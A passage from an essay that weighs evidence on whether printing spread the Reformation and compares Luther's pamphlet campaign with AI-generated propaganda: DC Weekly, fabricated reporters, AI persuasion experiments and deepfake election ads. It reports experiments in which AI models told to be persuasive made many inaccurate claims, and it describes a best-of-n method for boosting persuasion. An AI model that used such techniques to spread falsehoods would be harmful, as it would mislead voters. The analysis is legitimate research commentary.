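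With this method the effect becomes very large. Rubin's draft estimates it at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The 52.1 in the draft and the 29 in the published abstract refer to different years, so they are not rival estimates. Rubin attributes the decline to politics, the spread of presses to more cities and the Catholic recovery later in the century.

The gap between 11 points and 29, or between nothing and 52, depends entirely on using distance from Mainz as the instrument, but that distance might have affected religion directly in several ways. Mainz was the seat of an archbishop who helped elect the emperor. Having such a powerful archbishop nearby could have kept a town loyal to the Church or given it more reason to resent the Church. Mainz also lay on the Rhine, close to busy trade routes. Rubin found that distance from Mainz does not predict which cities governed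 themselves, had a bishop or were growing quickly, which is reassuring but covers only what he could measure. In one of his alternative calculations, the effect for 1600 disappears.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts the method. By 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries had presses, so distance from Mainz can hardly have kept a town from having one in 1500. Neighbouring towns also tend to resemble one another, so distance from almost any point on the map can appear to explain which of them became Protestant. To show this, Zhao repeated a calculation by the economist Davide Cantoni that linked Protestantism to distance from Wittenberg, replacing Wittenberg with 25 other places in turn. Twenty-four of them gave statistically significant results. Taken literally, one of these results would mean that being closer to Rome made a German city more likely to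 become Protestant.

Zhao ran these tests on Wittenberg but not on Mainz, so they weaken Rubin's larger estimates without refuting them. The 11-point estimate is easier to defend. Individual cities do not settle the question. Cologne was one of the busiest printing towns in Germany and stayed Catholic, while Wittenberg had no press until 1502 and so would count as a city without one.

A more basic difficulty with comparing cities is that those without a press had pamphlets too. Zhao also traced 186 of Luther's pamphlets that came out in more than one city. On average, editions from places more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg appeared only about a month later than those from closer by. When the first territories became officially Protestant, around 1525, Luther's writings had been all over the Empire for years.

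If so, comparing cities with presses to cities without them cannot measure the whole effect of printing. The difference could be small because print mattered little, or it could be small even if the Reformation would have failed everywhere without print. Moeller's claim was about a Germany with no presses at all, so this kind of comparison cannot test it.

Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, look instead at what the presses printed. Using data on European cities between 1454 and 1600, they find that competition among a city's printers predicts the content of its books, and that cities whose presses issued more Protestant material were more likely to change their institutions. Because a city already leaning towards reform might have attracted more printers, they use changes in competition caused by printers' deaths, which usually had nothing to do with religion. A printer's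 death could still have affected reform in other ways, for instance if he had been a leading local Evangelical.

Their result fits what is known about individual printers. Leading firms in Leipzig, Augsburg, Basel and Nuremberg all printed material for the indulgence campaign of 1515. Pettegree notes that within four years all of them were printing Luther. Presumably not all of them had come to share his views. A printer whose rivals were making money from Luther had a strong reason to print him too, whatever the printer's own beliefs.

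### Luther's letters, visits and students

Luther reached distant cities through letters, visits and students as well as pamphlets. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020), which Rubin co-wrote, uses Luther's surviving letters, a record of his journeys and his university's enrolment lists to compare 300 cities of the Empire. It excludes Wittenberg and Erfurt, where Luther had lived. The contacts all date from before 1523, when the first cities formally adopted reform. The last column gives the difference that remains after adjusting for size, trade, universities, bishops, distance from Wittenberg, printing and other features.

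| Contact with Luther by the end of 1522 | Protestant by 1530, with contact | Protestant by 1530, without | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wrote to someone there | 46% | 17% | 13.6 points |
| He visited | 50% | 16% | 18.6 points |
| The city sent students to Wittenberg | 38% | 7% | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 12.4 points |

The adjustment removes about half of the raw gap for letters and visits, and two-thirds for students. RFBerlin's October 2025 press release, *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread*, gives only the raw percentages.

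Two towns on Lake Constance show how such contacts might have worked. Konstanz and Überlingen are eight miles apart, and both were small self-governing cities without a press in 1500. Überlingen had no known contact with Luther, while Konstanz had exchanged letters with him and sent five students to Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, helped to burn the papal bull against Luther, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the city council. Konstanz adopted the Reformation in 1527, although it had a Catholic bishop, whom it drove out. Überlingen arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic. Luther's books had evidently reached Überlingen, since it publicly burned them in 1521, but the town had no one like Blarer with personal ties to him.

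Becker and colleagues control for whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it printed Luther's works, so his contacts made a difference even among cities that were alike in those respects. But they do not report how large the effect of printing itself was, so it is hard to tell whether printing still matters in this study. They do say that printing cannot explain why some cities adopted reform early and others did not. That is believable if, as Zhao's dates suggest, nearly every city had access to the pamphlets.

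They also ran a simulation of 328 cities on the trade routes, 68 of which had become Protestant by 1530. It began with Wittenberg and six nearby cities. When a city could convert only after two of its trading neighbours had, the Reformation never spread beyond the original seven. When only Luther's contacts could convert a city, they had to succeed 56 per cent of the time to produce 68 Protestant cities, which is implausible, since only 36 per cent of the cities in contact with him had actually converted. When cities could convert either way, a success rate of 32 per cent was enough. On this account, Wittenberg was isolated, so the movement needed Luther's personal ties to start in distant cities, and trade then carried it to their neighbours. But the simulation leaves out printing, so it cannot show that the movement could have spread without it.

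The bigger problem is that Luther's contacts were not random. He wrote to people who might help him, and a town with reformers was more likely to send him students, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that students who arrived before 1517 made no difference to whether their home towns later became Protestant. This suggests that Luther's teaching after the quarrel began mattered, rather than an older connection with the university. But the finding would fit equally well if printed works had drawn the later students to Wittenberg. Blarer enrolled in 1520, when Luther was already the most widely printed author in Germany, and it would be surprising if the students who came that year had read nothing by him.

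Personal influence could also work against reform. Erasmus opposed breaking with Rome and had a large network of correspondents. Becker, Pfaff and colleagues (2023), in *Competing Social Influence in Contested Diffusion*, find that cities in Luther's network tended to adopt the Reformation, while ties to Erasmus were associated with its suppression. They compare Erasmus's influence to fire-fighting because it seems to have worked only after reform had begun to spread. Erasmus was also a bestselling author, so both men could reach readers through print.

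### What rulers allowed

The Edict of Worms failed across the Empire as a whole, but Bagchi notes that many cities passed ordinances to support it and enforced them strictly.

Rulers with firmer control over larger territories were better able to suppress the Reformation. In the Low Countries, which Charles V ruled directly as his family's inheritance, Antwerp, Amsterdam and Utrecht all had personal ties to Luther, and none adopted the early Reformation. Becker and colleagues point to the Habsburg regents, who empowered magistrates to censor Lutheran books and to arrest, and sometimes execute, preachers. Catholic universities at Louvain and Cologne also had influence there. Francis I of France showed some interest in reform at first, then turned against it. Pettegree writes that anyone caught in these countries with a text connected to Luther risked death, so printers there disguised his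 books.

Readers could still find Luther in this form, but they could not easily form a church based on his teaching, and he gave them little help. When a group of Evangelicals travelled from Antwerp in 1530 to ask for his blessing on a church of their own, he told them to conform or leave. Protestantism revived in both countries from the middle of the century under the influence of John Calvin's Geneva, and smuggled books contributed to the revival. Even then, the printers of Caen in Normandy began reprinting Calvinist works for local congregations only as official controls loosened.

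The best historical argument for Moeller's slogan, that earlier reformers with similar complaints had no presses and failed, has the same problem. Peter Waldo, Wyclif and Hus all attacked the wealth or authority of the Church, and the authorities either crushed their movements or confined them to a few places. Luther had the press, but he also had Frederick the Wise to protect him and an emperor whose armies were busy fighting the Ottomans. There is no historical case that separates the effect of the press from the effects of these other advantages.

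Pettegree warns that the natural affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated". For seventy years before Luther, presses had served the Catholic Church well. About half the books printed between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, service books or works of devotion. Luther and his printers had to create a different market, and they could do so openly only where a prince or a city council let them.

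Leipzig is perhaps the clearest case. It lies about 65 kilometres from Wittenberg and had once led the Empire in printing Luther, yet it remained officially Catholic until Duke Georg died in 1539 and his duchy turned Evangelical. Its printers issued one edition of Luther between 1531 and 1535, and twenty-one between 1541 and 1546.

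## How AI-generated propaganda compares

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, complain that people who compare AI with the printing press rarely specify which property of the press they mean. It could be the scale of printing, the speed of cultural change or the damage to existing authorities, and each would suggest a different policy. They distinguish a technology's structural effects, which follow from its mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and human choices. They count the fracture of the Catholic Church as contingent because, besides the press, it required a movement to translate texts into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers.

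The history of Luther's protectors supports Qadri and colleagues' claim about the Church, but their example of a structural effect is less secure. They argue that the press permanently ended the errors of hand-copying by producing thousands of identical texts. That is true within one print run, but printers in each town reset the type for Luther's pamphlets and introduced new errors. Qadri and colleagues concede that people can dispute where the line between structural and contingent falls.

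Drimmer disputes nearly every word of the slogan that the printing press "democratized knowledge." If printing means pressing marks onto a surface, Mesopotamian seals did that thousands of years earlier. If it means Gutenberg's machine, that also depended on paper, roads and customers who could already read. Drimmer also argues that making a commodity affordable isn't democracy, and that much of what the presses produced was rubbish. This is a good argument against people who present AI as liberation, but it does little to weaken a comparison of propaganda campaigns, which doesn't assume that print made anyone free or wise.

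Although the Reformation pamphlet war is an imperfect precedent, it can suggest what to ask about an AI campaign, including who pays for it, who carries its messages, and how an outsider could tell whether the public wants them. These questions are useful even if no one expects AI to split a church. Qadri and colleagues themselves want analogies to be made more precise rather than abandoned.

### Volume without buyers

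Reprints of Reformation pamphlets are evidence of demand because printers risked their own money on them. An AI-written article costs almost nothing to produce, so publishing a thousand of them doesn't show that anyone wants to read them.

Figures from the streaming service Deezer show that a large volume of AI-generated content can attract a small audience, though they concern music rather than propaganda. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, partly because Deezer excludes them from its recommendations. Up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Online popularity may therefore be weaker evidence of demand than a pamphlet's reprints, since faking demand in 1523 would have meant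 paying for a print run.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on production in a real propaganda campaign. It examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet until the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. At first the site's operators copied articles from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, changing little except the name of the source. From 20 September 2023 they used an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The published text sometimes contained traces of the model's instructions, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

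Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in the busier part of the earlier period. Their measure of topic diversity also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost double, although it is an increase of about 55 per cent. The operators may have changed their staff or budget at the same time, so AI may not account for all of these increases.

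In eight months, DC Weekly alone published more than twice as many articles as the number of pamphlet editions Köhler estimates the German-speaking lands produced in thirty years. But many of those articles were plain copies from before the site switched to AI, since copying text online was already free. AI let the site rewrite mainstream articles with the slant it wanted. As a human baseline, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites Russia's Internet Research Agency, where 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 campaign. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week, though the size of its staff is unknown.

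Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by surveying 880 American adults using twenty of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten stolen ones from before the switch and ten rewritten ones from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. The operators had published more without becoming less persuasive.

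### Invented authors in search of readers

Most of DC Weekly's articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper. Its operators could then use it to launch more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The story relied on people who already had an audience to spread it, as Luther's pamphlets relied on preachers.

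Propagandists still struggle to reach an audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence campaigns for OpenAI, told NPR that AI increases output and improves translation but doesn't put the result in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Reader Supported News) describes how a campaign called Operation Overload has emailed its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations, asking them to investigate. The tactic makes sense if even a debunking is publicity.

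Other operations try to borrow the reputation of journalists or experts. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that legitimate outlets published some of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community. Not all such material is false. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a set of probably fake accounts on X that posted AI-written comments blaming data centres for household electricity costs next to links to real news stories.

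Luther's campaign worked almost the opposite way, since he was one famous man whose name sold pamphlets. The false peasants of the 1520s are a closer match for the Iranian reporters. But a learned author had to write each peasant's part, while one operator with a chatbot can now supply dozens of characters. Invented people still have a serious weakness, which is that they cannot stand before an emperor, as Luther did at Worms, or win a council seat, as Thomas Blarer did in Konstanz.

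### How far AI changes minds

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) expect AI propaganda to be far more powerful than earlier propaganda. They coined the word "slopaganda" for unwanted AI-generated content that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that it exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed, and that repetition will make its claims seem truer. They also argue that AI makes it newly possible to fit the message to each person's location, personality and online habits, whereas every reader of a newspaper sees the same text, as did every buyer of a pamphlet edition.

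So far, experiments suggest this tailoring adds little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Giving a model information about the participant made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. Other forms of targeting, such as raising a different issue with each voter, could still be effective.

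Conversation made a much larger difference. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. In the 1520s, printed works could not respond to a reader's objections, and a preacher could respond only to the people in front of him.

The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. Models given this instruction shifted opinion by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But the instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62 per cent of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Under the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling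 a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed British policy issues by text without knowing whether their partner was human. The last column gives the shift in opinion compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

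| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| AI models | Instruction to provide information | About 12.9 |

The AI models averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from making more claims in the same time. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which gives some experimental support to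 Harari's worry about easily produced falsehoods.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation evidently has little lasting effect. But Luther's public heard from him for years, through print and preachers, and no one has yet tested the effect of many conversations with a persuasive AI.

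Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions. In the larger of their two experiments, a chat with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. That last finding may be the most relevant to Luther's pamphlets, which reached people who already resented the clergy.

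### Fabricated video and the 2026 midterms

Fabricated video and voice have no real counterpart in the 1520s. A woodcut could put the papal crown on a dragon, but nobody could mistake it for a recording. Yet Farooq and de Vreese (2025) report in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation* that political deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos of real people) can have marginal effects on how people see politicians in experiments. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan, and influencers and political consultants in India, and found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main impact. The papal dragon is a fair comparison for fakes that are obvious.

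Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns.

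Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that the advertisements failed to move voters, and that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. These results fit the sceptics' view, but they are weak evidence, because nobody can know whether Talarico would have won by more without the advertisements.

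Sceptics' stronger evidence comes from before AI. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) argues that AI's predicted effects on the 2024 elections never arrived, and that advertising was never very persuasive. It cites a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) likewise expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve.

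The large effects in experiments are compatible with the small effects in the field, because researchers paid participants to sit through a political conversation. Luther's readers, by contrast, chose to buy his pamphlets. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that campaigns could easily get voters to talk to a chatbot for that long. Klincewicz and colleagues would reply that even small effects are dangerous in close elections, which is true if the messages reach enough people. For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on advertisements and articles. They can't be as confident about chatbots, because the evidence on conversation is still new and people already consult chatbots by choice.

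AI fakes could also do harm without persuading anyone. Josephine Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts are concerned voters will start to doubt what is real. Warnings about fakes can have the same effect. In a Canadian study that Farooq and de Vreese describe, a short video about AI-generated political disinformation made people more sceptical of false stories, but also of real news.

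### Who can stop a campaign

In the 1520s, hundreds of small decisions by printers and local rulers determined which pamphlets appeared. Today a few companies run the most capable AI models, and OpenAI can ban a group of Russian or Iranian users wherever they are. Neither the pope nor the emperor had comparable power over the presses. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could also decide which causes their models will argue for. Nyhan and colleagues worry more about governments, which could use control over AI development to build their preferred account of events into the models.

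AI companies' control over their chatbots has large gaps. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, and chatbots were still producing election deepfakes shortly before the midterms.

Wheeler's comparison with the press works best for free models, which anyone can also download and run without a company's permission. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small free model, draft at least twelve replies at each turn. A second model then picked the reply it predicted would persuade most. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. However, the second model was a modified GPT-4o, so this method still depended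 on a company.

Social media platforms more closely resemble the Empire's patchwork of territories. Bluesky suspended 65 per cent of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while researchers found that X had taken minimal action. A propagandist can use the more tolerant platform, much as Luther's readers near Leipzig could get his works from Wittenberg. In the US, meanwhile, the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA all reduced the offices that worked with companies on foreign influence operations, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

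### Where "information warfare" misleads

"Information warfare" usually means an organised effort, by or for a state, to weaken an opponent or sway a population. The term suits DC Weekly and the Iranian reporters well but not Luther's campaign. Frederick the Wise protected Luther, but no state directed the pamphlets, and printers spread them for profit. Emperor Maximilian's earlier pamphlets and the Catholic replies that Duke Georg supported fit the term better.

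The term also doesn't fit much of what people now make with AI. American campaign advertisements, even when misleading, are ordinary electioneering. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, notes that much synthetic content exists to attract attention or rank high in search results. The people who produce it for money follow demand, as the printers of Augsburg did. But a printer needed someone to buy a particular text, while a website funded by advertising can profit from a reader who glances at an article and believes none of it.
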